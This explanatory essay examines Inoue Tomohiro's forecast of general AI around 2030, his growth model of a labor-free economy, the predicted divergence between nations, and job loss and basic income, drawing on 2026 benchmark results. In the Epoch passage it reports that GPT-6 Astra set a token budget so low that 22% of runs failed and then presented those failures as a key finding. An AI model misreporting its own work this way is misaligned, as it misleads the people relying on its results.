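# Inoue Tomohiro's Pure Mechanized Economy and the Second Great Divergence Forecast for 2030

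## Inoue's thesis and the forecast of general AI around 2030

Inoue Tomohiro (井上智洋) is a macroeconomist at Komazawa University in Tokyo. Since 2015 he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, 汎用AI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of task a person can, will transform how economies grow, and since 2016 he has put its arrival at around 2030. AGI would lead to what he calls a pure mechanized economy (純粋機械化経済), in which machines, including AI and robots, produce everything without human labor. Countries that adopted AGI early would grow faster every year while growth elsewhere stayed slow. Inoue calls this gap the second great divergence (第二の大分岐). The first came in the nineteenth century, when the industrializing West pulled away from most of Asia and Africa.

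Inoue studied computer science and worked at an IT company before going to graduate school in economics, as he explained in *人工知能は未来の経済をどう変えるか？* ("How Will AI Change the Economy of the Future?"), an invited talk to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In the same talk, he described the AI社会論研究会, a study group on AI and society that he founded in February 2015 with Takahashi Koichi of the research institute RIKEN. According to a speaker's profile from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, he received a degree from Keio University in 1997 and a doctorate from Waseda University in 2011, and became a lecturer at Komazawa University in 2015 and an associate professor there in 2017.

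His thesis is a chain of four claims:

1. AGI will appear around 2030.
2. Once machines can replace labor in production, growth will accelerate year after year in the countries that adopt them, and the others will fall behind.
3. Most people will lose their paid work.
4. A basic income, an equal cash payment to every individual without conditions and regardless of income, will then be necessary.

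Only the first claim contains a date. The other three would be just as strong or as weak if AGI arrived in 2050. The date makes the subject urgent. Inoue concedes in *なぜAI時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？* ("Why Will Direction Work Grow Explosively in the Age of AI?") (2025) that people could dismiss the whole subject as science fiction if such an AI were far off.

### Eleven years of the same argument

Most of the argument was in place from the start. Inoue (2015), in *The Second Great Divergence*, a paper for a special interest group of the Society, assumed that AGI "substitutes perfectly for human labor". He concluded from this that the growth rate would rise over the years, that the employment rate and labor's share of income would approach 0%, and that capital's share would approach 100%. He proposed a basic income for workers who own no capital. The next year he wrote a three-page version about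 growth alone, with the same title, for the Society's annual conference. Inoue's journal article *第二の大分岐* (2017) has an English abstract identical to that of the 2015 paper.

Inoue's book for general readers, *人工知能と経済の未来* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"), came out in July 2016 as a 249-page paperback in the Bunshun Shinsho series. Its subtitle translates as "The Great Employment Collapse of 2030". A decade later, Inoue summarized the book on one of his slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the Society of 2050"). The slide lists the four claims and a fifth, that demand may fail to keep up with supply and cause a deep deflationary slump.

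Inoue's *純粋機械化経済* first appeared in 2019. Nikkei reissued it as a two-volume paperback in 2022, so catalogues show both dates. The publisher's blurb for the second volume still dates an "AI-era great divergence" to 2030. *AI失業* ("AI Unemployment") followed in 2023, then the 2025 article and the 2026 slides. The structure of the argument has hardly changed across these works, but the forecast date, the grounds for it and the meaning of "AGI" have all changed.

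### From land and labor to machines alone

Inoue's case depends on a distinction between narrow and general AI. A narrow system (特化型AI) does one or two tasks, such as playing shogi or sorting images. A general system (AGI) would have the range of a person, who can play shogi, tell cats from dogs, do office work and hold a conversation.

In 2016 Inoue tied the distinction between narrow AI and AGI to an idea from economic history, the general-purpose technology, which affects every industry and sets off a chain of complementary inventions. The steam engine was followed by the internal combustion engine and the electric motor, and then by the computer and the internet, whose revolution he dates from the release of Windows 95. In his view, AGI would also be a general-purpose technology, and the inventions that follow from it would include electronic secretaries and general-purpose robots (machines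 that can do most physical work as well as a person). Narrow AI did not qualify because each system was good for only one purpose. This distinction was clearer in 2016 than it is now. By 2025 Inoue was describing single models that write, translate, program, reason about mathematics and recognize images, but still fall short of what he means by AGI.

He then sorts economic history into three stages by what production needs.

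In the first stage, which began with settled farming around 10,000 BC, the inputs are land and labor. Because people cannot manufacture land, they need more workers to grow more crops. Those workers also have to be fed, so output per head stays roughly flat for thousands of years. Economists call this the Malthusian trap.

The Industrial Revolution replaced land with machines. Inoue stresses that machines, unlike land, are themselves a product, so an economy can invest part of its output in more machines, which then produce more output. Labor still limits growth, because each machine added to a fixed number of workers increases output by less than the one before. He calls this stage, which we live in now, the mechanized economy (機械化経済).

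In the third stage, the bottleneck disappears and machines alone produce the output, including more machines. The growth mathematics of the second claim follows from this change. Inoue credits the French economist Thomas Piketty with the phrase "pure robot economy" for this stage. Within months he had his own term, "pure mechanized economy", which appears in Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命*, a report of a talk he gave in August 2016.

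The 2016 paper moves too loosely from AGI replacing *most* human labor to an economy in which capital is the *only* input, since some labor would remain. Inoue was more careful in a September 2018 lecture, which Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism summarized under the title *人工知能は未来の経済・社会をどう変えるか？* (2018). He said people would still do research and development, manage production and plan products, while machines did the direct work of making things. The first stage has also changed slightly, in a way that doesn't affect the forecast. In the 2026 slides it is a "pre-mechanized economy" of cottage industry with labor as its only input, and land is no longer included.

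### Where 2030 came from

Inoue took the 2030 date from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit that promotes research towards AGI. In the conference paper, he writes only that the Initiative expected the research and development to be within sight of its goal (目処が立つ) by 2030. A few paragraphs later, he reasons from AGI "appearing" around 2030. According to Hitachi's report of the August talk, engineers will have completed AGI by about then, and the subtitle of the July paperback puts the collapse of employment in that year. Years could separate seeing how to build AGI, building it, and putting it into most workplaces.

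The Initiative's own forecast had a thin basis. Its chairperson, Yamakawa Hiroshi, explained in an April 2017 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), that the Initiative had asked its own circle for estimates and averaged them. These people had joined an organization whose purpose was to bring AGI about, and people who think that hopeless seldom join. Inoue was also close to this circle, since Takahashi, who co-founded the study group with him, was the Initiative's vice-chair. Inoue's forecast and the Initiative's therefore count as one forecast, though 2030 may still be right. Inoue himself told his 2018 audience that many AI researchers doubted anyone could develop AGI at all.

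The optimism was based on the whole brain architecture approach, which means writing a machine-learning module for each major part of the brain, such as the neocortex or the hippocampus, and then joining the modules into one system. Yamakawa thought much of the work was already done. In his view, image-recognition networks had overtaken the brain's visual pathway, and deep learning could partly explain about half of the neocortex's 14 billion neurons. Takahashi was more cautious at the August 2016 event, where he presented the approach as a set of hypotheses still being tested and noted that the brain divides into modules fairly well at large scale but poorly at small scale. The rival method, whole brain emulation, would copy all of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses into software. Inoue's 2018 timeline has brain-architecture AI starting in 2030 and emulation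 in 2120.

AI instead developed through large language models, followed by agents built on them. By 2025 Inoue was treating AGI as an extension of generative AI and AI agents, and his argument no longer included brain architecture. If AGI does arrive around 2030, the 2016 forecast will have been right about the date but wrong about how AGI would be developed.

One intermediate prediction counts in Inoue's favor. In the 2018 lecture, he relayed a forecast that AI would understand the meaning of words by about 2025, after which AGI might become possible. Whether language models "understand" anything is disputed, but they could work with meaning in practice before then. In 2025, Inoue judged that ChatGPT already answered questions across economics more accurately than the average economist, though it could not yet do an economist's research.

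That article also contains his earliest date for AGI, which his chart gives as "2027?". He noted that experts kept moving their forecasts earlier and that recent ones were converging on 2027. He cited two much-read forecasts by former OpenAI researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Inoue warned readers not to accept such predictions uncritically, but wrote that although AGI in 2027 was not certain, nobody could rule it out any longer. In the 2026 slides the same chart reads "around 2030?", although the deck still includes both 2027 forecasts. His date moved from 2030 to 2027 and back in little more than a year, which suggests that it roughly means "soon".

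Inoue tentatively expects robots to come after AGI, in the 2030s. In 2025 he gave two reasons: machines still struggled to pick up a ripe tomato or fold a shirt, and, more importantly, robots cost money to buy, install, power and maintain. AGI is software that people all over the world could use almost at once, though he expected companies to need years to reorganize their office work around it.

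The delay in robots is a problem for his timetable. A pure mechanized economy needs machines that can build houses, pick fruit and care for the old. But on the 2026 slides, the growth paths of nations split when AGI arrives in 2030, and the diagram of an economy without labor is labeled "after the appearance of AGI". With robots arriving at some point in the 2030s and spreading slowly after that, 2030 could at most be the year when office work starts to disappear, and the pure mechanized economy would come a decade or more later.

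### Two definitions, and AI at the end of 2026

Whether the date holds also depends on what would count as AGI. Inoue has recently given two definitions:

- **2025:** AI that can do most of the tasks possible on a computer, at least as well as the average specialist in each task.
- **2026:** AI that can do most of the work an average worker can do with a PC.

Both definitions leave out physical work, and both say "most" because Inoue thinks some judgments will stay with people. But the 2025 definition is harder to meet. For example, it requires an AI to prepare a company's tax return as well as an average tax accountant, while under the 2026 definition this task hardly matters because the average worker could not do it either. An AI could meet the 2026 definition and still fall far short of the 2025 one. Despite adopting the easier definition, Inoue moved his forecast for AGI about three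 years later.

In 2025 Inoue explained why he prefers this kind of standard to one that requires, say, Nobel-level discoveries. He cares more about the range of tasks an AI can do than about its peak ability. Once a system is as good as the average specialist, an employer can use it in place of a person, and the remaining question is how many tasks it can do at that level.

The research group Epoch AI has run something close to that test. Its staff gave AI models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The models did better at well-defined work like coding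 and data analysis than at work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (a cap on the text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and presented those failures as a key finding about the models. However, the testers had to drop a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

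A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

AI agents score lower on freelance work, but their scores are rising faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid project, in fields from architecture to video, at a quality the client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that success on such tests would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the projects are neatly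 specified in advance.

All of these tests compare AI with specialists, so they bear on the 2025 definition, and by that definition AGI had not arrived at the end of 2026. It is harder to say whether AI had met the looser definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and organizes calendars. Those tasks are much of what an average worker does with a PC, and 72.6% is literally "most", though an employer would not accept a clerk who failed at a quarter of the work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

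For computer work, the 2030 forecast looks much less bold than it did in 2016, and general AI by the 2026 definition may arrive even sooner. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to hand his own tasks to AI in an earlier trial, and it failed at all of them. He expects that to change by the end of the decade.

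## How production without labor would speed up growth and divide nations

Inoue's second claim is that in countries where machines could do everything workers do, output would grow faster every year. He reaches this result by changing the production function, the formula that gives output from the inputs used and the level of technology.

### Why growth levels off when production needs workers

Economists often describe a modern economy with the Cobb-Douglas production function:

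Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and equals capital's share of income, which textbooks often put at one third. Because α is below 1, each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before if the workforce stays the same. With α = 1/3, doubling capital raises output by only 26%.

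The economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model adds a rule for how capital builds up. A country invests a fixed share s of its output, and a fixed share δ of its capital wears out each year. Suppose that s is 20% and δ is 5%, and set A and L to 1. With one unit of capital, the economy produces one unit of output, invests 0.20 and loses 0.05 to wear, so its capital grows quickly. With eight units of capital, it produces only two units of output. Investment and wear are then both 0.40, so capital and output stop growing and the economy is in Solow's steady state.

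Inoue argues that China, India and postwar Japan could grow at 7% or 10% a year because they were still approaching the steady state, while the United States and today's Japan grow at 1% or 2% because they have reached it.

From then on, only better technology raises income per head. If A grows at a rate g, output per head grows at g/(1−α), which is more than g because a richer country also buys more machines. With α = 1/3 and g = 1.33%, the result is 2% a year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near that rate for 150 years. In this model, a country that saves more ends up richer but grows no faster in the long run.

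### Taking labor out of the formula

In a pure mechanized economy, labor drops out of the production function, leaving Y = AK. The hundredth machine adds as much output as the first because no shortage of workers limits it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Inoue derives the growth rate in his 2026 slides from three equations, where a dot over a letter means its change per year:

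1. **Output:** Y = AK.
2. **Capital:** K̇ = sY − δK, which is investment minus wear, as in Solow's model.
3. **Technology:** Ȧ/A = g, so that A = A₀·e^(gt). A₀ is the level of technology at the start, t is the number of years since then, and e is the constant 2.718.

Dividing the second equation by K and replacing Y with AK gives the growth rate of capital, sA − δ. Output is A times K, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

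Ẏ/Y = s·A₀·e^(gt) − δ + g

Only the first term changes over time, and it rises because machines keep getting better at making more machines. If technology never improved, g would be zero and growth would stay at sA₀ − δ. Removing labor therefore lets an economy grow by accumulating capital alone, but growth accelerates only if technology keeps improving.

Adding up the growth over time gives the level of output:

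Y = Y₀·e^[(s·A₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1) + (g − δ)t]

This number becomes enormous but stays finite for every t. Economists call this pattern double-exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth is more extreme because output would become infinite at a definite date.

The following illustrative figures use s = 0.2, δ = 5% and A₀ = 0.25 to compare Inoue's economy with a Cobb-Douglas economy that grows at a steady 2% per head.

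| Years after the switch | Cobb-Douglas, g = 1.33% | AK, g = 1.33% | AK, g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 22.4% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 6.1% | 60.9% |

At the ordinary pace of technical progress, the acceleration is slow. The AK economy would have lower total output than the Cobb-Douglas economy for about the first 18 years. After 50 years, it would produce 5.6 times as much as at the start, compared with 2.7 times for the Cobb-Douglas economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy. In this example, growth would reach 30% a year after about 143 years with g at 1.33%, and after about 36 years with g at 5%.

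Growth also depends on the starting value A₀. At 0.25, the first year's investment only just replaces worn-out machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same rates of investment and depreciation for the US economy, but start with a capital stock of 2.5 times annual output. That ratio would correspond to an A₀ of 0.4, and growth would then begin at 4.3% and reach 8.3% after 30 years, even with g at 1.33%. Nobody can measure A₀ for an economy that does not exist yet, so the formula gives a reason to expect acceleration but can't predict its timing.

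Inoue assumes a fixed saving rate, though people might save less as they become rich. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how savers behave, saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

### Could machines speed up research?

An economic explosion within a few decades therefore depends largely on faster technical progress. In *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?*, Inoue (2025) expects automated scientific research to provide it, but his 2026 slides keep g constant. If machines did the research, a growing stock of machines would do more research and g would rise, so growth would accelerate faster than in his formula. Trammell and Korinek find that automating both production and research would generally lead to hyperbolic growth, at least until some scarce resource limits it.

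Raising g is hard because new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that 1% more research effort eventually yields about a third of 1% more technology. On that estimate, research effort has to grow 4% a year to keep g at 1.33%, and 15% a year to keep it at 5%.

Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of chips might grow by 15% a year for decades. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. A rate of 5% is therefore not absurd, but it depends on AI software matching the brain.

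OpenAI has published some evidence on how close AI is to doing research without human labor. In November, its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model for its users.

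OpenAI had reported earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. The company expected computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and overall progress to lag behind its measurements.

A doubling in seven months supports Inoue's premise for AI research, but the A in his formula covers the whole economy, including drugs, batteries and ways of building houses. An agent can run a software experiment within hours, while a drug trial or a new factory process takes months or years. Trammell and Korinek similarly warn that if research depends on what people learn from producing things, even a vast number of virtual Einsteins would have to wait for the economy to generate that information. OpenAI's figures are therefore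 good evidence that g is rising in software, but only weak evidence that it will rise elsewhere.

### The second great divergence

Inoue expects AGI to divide countries as the steam engine did in the nineteenth century. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz popularized the name "great divergence" for that earlier split.

Inoue's chart of the first divergence shows income per head, while his chart of the second shows the growth rate. A widening gap in growth rates means that the gap in incomes widens faster and faster. In the example with g at 5%, an AK economy would produce 5.6 times its original output after 20 years, while a country still growing at 2% would produce 1.5 times.

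The model also explains why the laggards would not catch up. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, a country with few machines gets a lot of extra output from each new one, which is how postwar Japan closed much of its gap with the West. With Y = AK, a new machine adds the same amount everywhere, so poor countries lose that advantage. A latecomer that adopted the same technology and saved at the same rate would match the leaders' growth rate at once, but its income would remain the same fraction of theirs.

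Inoue's 2026 slides add that the countries on the rising path will dominate the stagnating ones. This claim rests entirely on the historical analogy. It does not follow from the growth model, which has no trade, foreign investment or armies. The analogy has also changed. In the slides, Asian countries remained stagnant and the West came to dominate them, but in 2016 Inoue wrote that Asian and African economies stagnated *because* Western countries plundered them. If plunder caused the stagnation, slow adoption of a technology would not be enough to repeat it.

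Very unequal growth could still fund large differences in military power. The slides also mention Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that authoritarian states might put AGI to military use. These points make domination a worrying possibility, but Inoue presents it as the expected outcome. The possibility also adds some urgency to his 2025 recommendation that Japan invest national funds in AGI development.

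Inoue's own account of how the technology would spread weakens the link between early adoption and divergence. He thinks the cost of robots would delay their adoption most in small companies and developing countries, whereas AGI software could reach everyone almost at once. If he is right and developers do not restrict access, most countries would get the software at about the same time but differ in how many machines they could afford.

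Saving permanently affects growth in the AK model, so the model can show how large that difference might be. Take two countries with the same technology as in the example and g at 1.33%. The one that invests 30% of its output grows at 3.8% at the start and 7.5% after 30 years, while the one that invests 15% grows at 0.1% and then 1.9%. The second great divergence could therefore happen even if every country adopted AGI on the same day, because access to capital would divide them. Inoue's slides give a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. A Japanese factory could raise that money far more easily than a farm in a poor country.

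### The tasks that machines cannot do

The production function Y = AK describes an economy with both AGI and general-purpose robots. AGI alone would not be enough, because AGI as Inoue defines it does not cover physical work.

A rough calculation shows what AGI might do without robots. Suppose that workers receive two thirds of income, that half of that pays for work done on computers, and that machines take over that half. If the economy keeps its Cobb-Douglas form, capital's share α rises from one third to two thirds. With g at 1.33%, steady growth per head then doubles from 2% to 4%. That would be a very large change for a rich country, but growth would settle at 4% rather than keep accelerating.

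Even that result may be too optimistic. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, a large enough amount of one input can make up for having very little of another. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that tasks are "weak links", so the scarcest task limits total output. For example, more architectural drawings can't make up for a missing roofer.

They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which expresses how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and infinite under perfect substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They then suppose that AI becomes *infinitely* productive at every task that a remote worker could do with a computer, which is very close to Inoue's definition of AGI. If those tasks account for a third of GDP, the effect is to multiply GDP by

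(1/(1 − 1/3))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, the one-time gain is a little under 20%. It rises to 50% with σ at 0.5 and about 240% at 0.75. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice, some office workers would move into building or care work, and some of the extra output would pay for new machines and research, so the full gain should be larger.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in Inoue's, if machines eventually do every task, the economy becomes an AK economy with improving technology, and growth explodes. But if 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

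The same paper simulates the path to either outcome. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The slower simulation depends on an estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti based this estimate on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If companies automated only half as much as ChatGPT reported, the estimate falls to 0.1 points. The argument about weak links is much more certain than the dates. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the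 gap between the two camps' growth forecasts largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

Inoue expects a few people to go on working in research, management and care, and he thinks current AI methods cannot supply the original judgments that new products need. If other inputs cannot make up for this human work, it will limit growth no matter how many robots a country builds. Y = AK can still hold approximately while a few people keep their jobs, but only if machines could substitute for them well enough.

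Two results in Trammell and Korinek's review help his case. The first is that if robots could build more robots without human labor, capital could multiply rapidly even while restaurants and nursing homes still needed staff. In their example, consumption grows at only a fraction α of capital's growth rate, but consumption growth still accelerates if the robots keep improving. The example depends on a Cobb-Douglas formula for consumer goods. If the production of those goods had weak links, human labor would hold back consumption.

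The second result is that if people can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, even if they never get cheaper. An AK economy would then arrive without a sudden breakthrough, though perhaps long after 2030. It had not begun by 2025, when capital and labor still complemented each other and growth was not rising.

Natural resources are a separate limit, because machines cannot produce more land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If it were 5% and stayed there, capital's share could rise to 95%, and steady growth would be g/(1 − 0.95), or twenty times g. With g at 1.33%, growth would rise towards a ceiling of about 27% a year. This would rule out the endless acceleration Inoue describes, but a country growing at close to that rate would still pull far ahead of one growing at 2%.

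## Why workers would lose their jobs and why Inoue wants a basic income

Inoue's third claim is that most people would lose their paid work. He doesn't assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, an idea he called a fallacy in his 2018 talk. Power looms eliminated the jobs of handloom weavers, and cars those of coachmen, but he accepted that new technology had never raised unemployment in the long run, because workers changed jobs. He argues that with AGI, workers would no longer be able to do this.

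### Nowhere left to move

In his 2026 slides, Inoue draws the history of work as a repeating cycle. Machines make farming more productive, food gets cheaper, and people buy more of it until they have enough. Farms then need fewer workers, and the rest move into industry. The same happens in industry, and workers move into services, after which the diagram shows only a question mark.

People could move to new kinds of work because human intelligence is versatile. A farm worker could learn to run a lathe, and a lathe operator could learn to answer phones. In his 2025 article, Inoue points out that AI becomes more like a person as engineers improve it, while a steam engine never does. Workers replaced by narrow AI can still move to other jobs, but AGI would already be doing those jobs because it could learn them too. More public spending might not help either. According to Hitachi's report of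 his 2016 talk, Inoue warned that the extra demand could just create more work for machines.

Inoue sees little difference between replacing workers and making them more productive, which is what many economists say AI will do instead. Software that drafts presentations helps an office worker, but it would replace someone employed only to draft them. The effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy when higher productivity lowers the price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

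If workers in an industry become twice as productive and the price of their product halves, employment there is multiplied by 2^(ε−1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, assumed constant. Employment therefore falls if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, which might describe a necessity like rice, 29% of the jobs disappear. At 1.5, which might describe a luxury, employment grows by 41%.

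This explains why one industry sheds workers, but not why a whole economy would. Households that spend less on rice can spend more at restaurants, which then hire more people. Inoue's conclusion therefore depends on both parts of his argument, but mostly on the second, that AGI would take the new restaurant jobs as well.

### Why the office comes first

However, AGI as Inoue defines it can't wait on tables. He expects office work to shrink first because companies could adopt software quickly, while robots are still clumsy and expensive. Generative AI already affects writers, designers and consultants, and he expects AI agents to affect accounting, personnel, customer support and sales. Hairdressing is his example of work that will take much longer to automate. Every head is different, a mistake of a few millimeters shows, nobody can undo a cut, a good haircut is hard to define, and a robot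 with scissors could hurt someone.

In *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, Inoue (2021) estimated how long physical work might take to automate. In 2017, a Japanese government council had planned to automate logistics completely by 2030. Inoue thought the technology would only just be ready by then, partly because robots were bad at picking goods off shelves. He expected it to take about 15 more years to spread, and thought that people would still be watching monitors for anything unexpected in 2045.

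Office workers could therefore still find other jobs in the years between AGI and capable robots. Inoue wants many of them to move into construction, care and restaurants, and he wants the pay and status of those jobs to rise. He says some of his students would be happier working in a restaurant than at a desk. Other office workers would stay to do "direction work", which means telling AI what to make, or "ghost work", the hidden human labor that keeps AI systems running, such as labeling violent images. The argument that workers have no other jobs to move into applies fully only once robots are good and cheap.

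### The one-tenth estimate

In October 2015, Inoue published an article in the magazine *Weekly Economist* titled, in translation, "Occupations That AI Will Take: In 30 Years, a Tenth of the Population Will Be Able to Work". He cites it in both his 2018 and 2026 slides, alongside a well-known 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University on which occupations computers could take over. Neither set of slides contains a calculation of the one-tenth figure.

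If only a tenth of Japan's population were still working, about 80% of jobs would be lost. Japan had about 127 million people in 2015, and about 64 million of them had jobs, so 13 million workers would be about a fifth of that workforce. 陳 (2018), in *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》*, a Taiwanese review of Inoue's 2016 book, describes the figure as 90% of people losing their work, but many of those 90% are children and pensioners who have no job to lose.

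The estimate also goes far beyond what studies of automation found at the time. Two months after the article, the Nomura Research Institute and Osborne reported that AI and robots could replace 49% of Japan's workforce within 10 to 20 years. Even if employers automated every job they could, about a quarter of the population would still be working. Inoue's estimate that only a tenth would work assumes that AGI and robots would also do most of the remaining jobs.

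Thirty years from 2015 is 2045, when Inoue later expected logistics to be almost fully automatic. The year 2030 in his book's subtitle, "Great Employment Collapse of 2030", makes more sense as the date when the collapse begins.

### Low wages or no work?

In the abstract of his 2017 article, Inoue has both the employment rate and labor's share of income approaching zero. One can happen without the other. To see this, add people back into his AK economy as an alternative to machines:

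Y = AK + cL

Here c is what one worker can produce in a year without machines. Competition between employers sets the wage at c. As the stock of machines grows, labor's share of income, cL/Y, falls towards zero, as Inoue says. But the wage stays at c, and everyone can still have a job.

Comparative advantage explains why anyone would hire a person when a machine is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can earn ¥10,000 an hour designing drugs, or ¥4,000 an hour keeping the books of four companies. A bookkeeper can handle one company an hour, worth ¥1,000, and can't design drugs. Putting the AI on bookkeeping would waste ¥6,000 an hour, so the bookkeeper keeps the job. In an AK economy, returns to machines never diminish, so there is always other profitable work for machines.

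Comparative advantage can keep people in work without keeping their wages high. Workers today earn a lot because they work with expensive equipment, and c could be very small without it. Robots would also cap wages. Inoue gives a price of up to about ¥4.5 million for Tesla's Optimus. Suppose a future robot at that price could do a whole job, and capital yields 25% a year before depreciation, as in the earlier example with A₀ at 0.25. The robot would have to earn its owner about ¥1.1 million a year, or about ¥280 an hour if it worked 4,000 hours, plus power and repairs. No employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work, and a person working 2,000 hours a year at ¥280 an hour would earn ¥560,000.

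Japan's minimum wage is above ¥1,000 an hour in every prefecture, so hiring someone at ¥280 would be illegal, and the result would be unemployment. Without a minimum wage, some people would take the job, and others would live on savings, family or welfare. Some might not find work at any wage, because training them and correcting their mistakes would cost more than they produced. Mass unemployment therefore depends on laws, benefits and hiring costs that Inoue's growth model leaves out.

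In the 2016 talk, Inoue said that employers would keep people on if machines cost more, and that the outcome would depend on how far real wages fell. In the 2021 essay, he wrote of workers who can't find jobs "or cannot earn sufficient income". His main example of the second group is people in creative work, where the most common income is ¥100,000 a year or less, and he doubts that this should be called employment.

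That wording is easier to defend than a claim of zero employment. It is also enough to support the case for a basic income, because a full-time worker earning ¥560,000 a year needs help almost as much as someone with no job.

### The work left to people

Inoue has never thought that all work would disappear. He expects people to keep some of the jobs in three areas, which he abbreviates as CMH:

- **Creativity:** writing novels, making films, research and planning new products.
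- **Management:** running companies and factories.
- **Hospitality:** care, nursing, hotel work and massage.

Even these would face competition. In 2016 he expected some bartenders to lose to robots while others held on.

His reason is that AI doesn't copy the whole human brain, and so lacks human experience and desires. A person with an itch they can't reach might invent a back-scratcher. An AI would need people to report the itch and to test whether the invention worked. This is true, but these tasks don't take many employees. A company could learn about the itch from customer complaints and pay a few volunteers to try the prototype.

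In the 2026 slides, Inoue also argues that the fear that AI might run out of control and destroy humanity contradicts the belief that all human work will vanish. As long as the danger exists, he says, people have to keep making the important decisions. That is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't show that companies will do so. A company under pressure from faster competitors might hand those decisions to AI anyway, and then both outcomes could occur.

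A continuing role for human inventors and managers is also hard to reconcile with his growth model. If they are indispensable, they are a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense. Their scarcity would raise their pay, so labor's share of income would not approach zero. If machines could do those jobs almost as well, there would be no technological reason for people to keep them. In 2018 Inoue showed two diagrams of the pure mechanized economy, one without people and one with people doing research and development. The 2026 slides include only the one without people.

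Hospitality is different, because customers may want a human nurse or waiter even when a robot is available. If households spent a fifth of their money on such services, most of that fifth would go to workers no matter how productive machines became elsewhere. A small set of human tasks could then employ many people. The number would depend on customers' tastes and on whether they had any money to spend.

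### Office jobs so far

Japan's labor market already looks somewhat like the first stage of Inoue's forecast. In 2025 he reported about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerical jobs, compared with about five in construction.

AI is probably not the main cause. Suzuki Fumihiko (2023), in *人手不足の構造要因* ("Structural Causes of the Labor Shortage"), a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, found the same pattern in November 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. Suzuki attributed it to the retirement of the baby boomers, who had filled many manual jobs, and to a mismatch between workers and jobs as more young people went through higher education. Inoue mainly blames the growing number of graduates across Asia, and only indirectly IT's reduction of office work.

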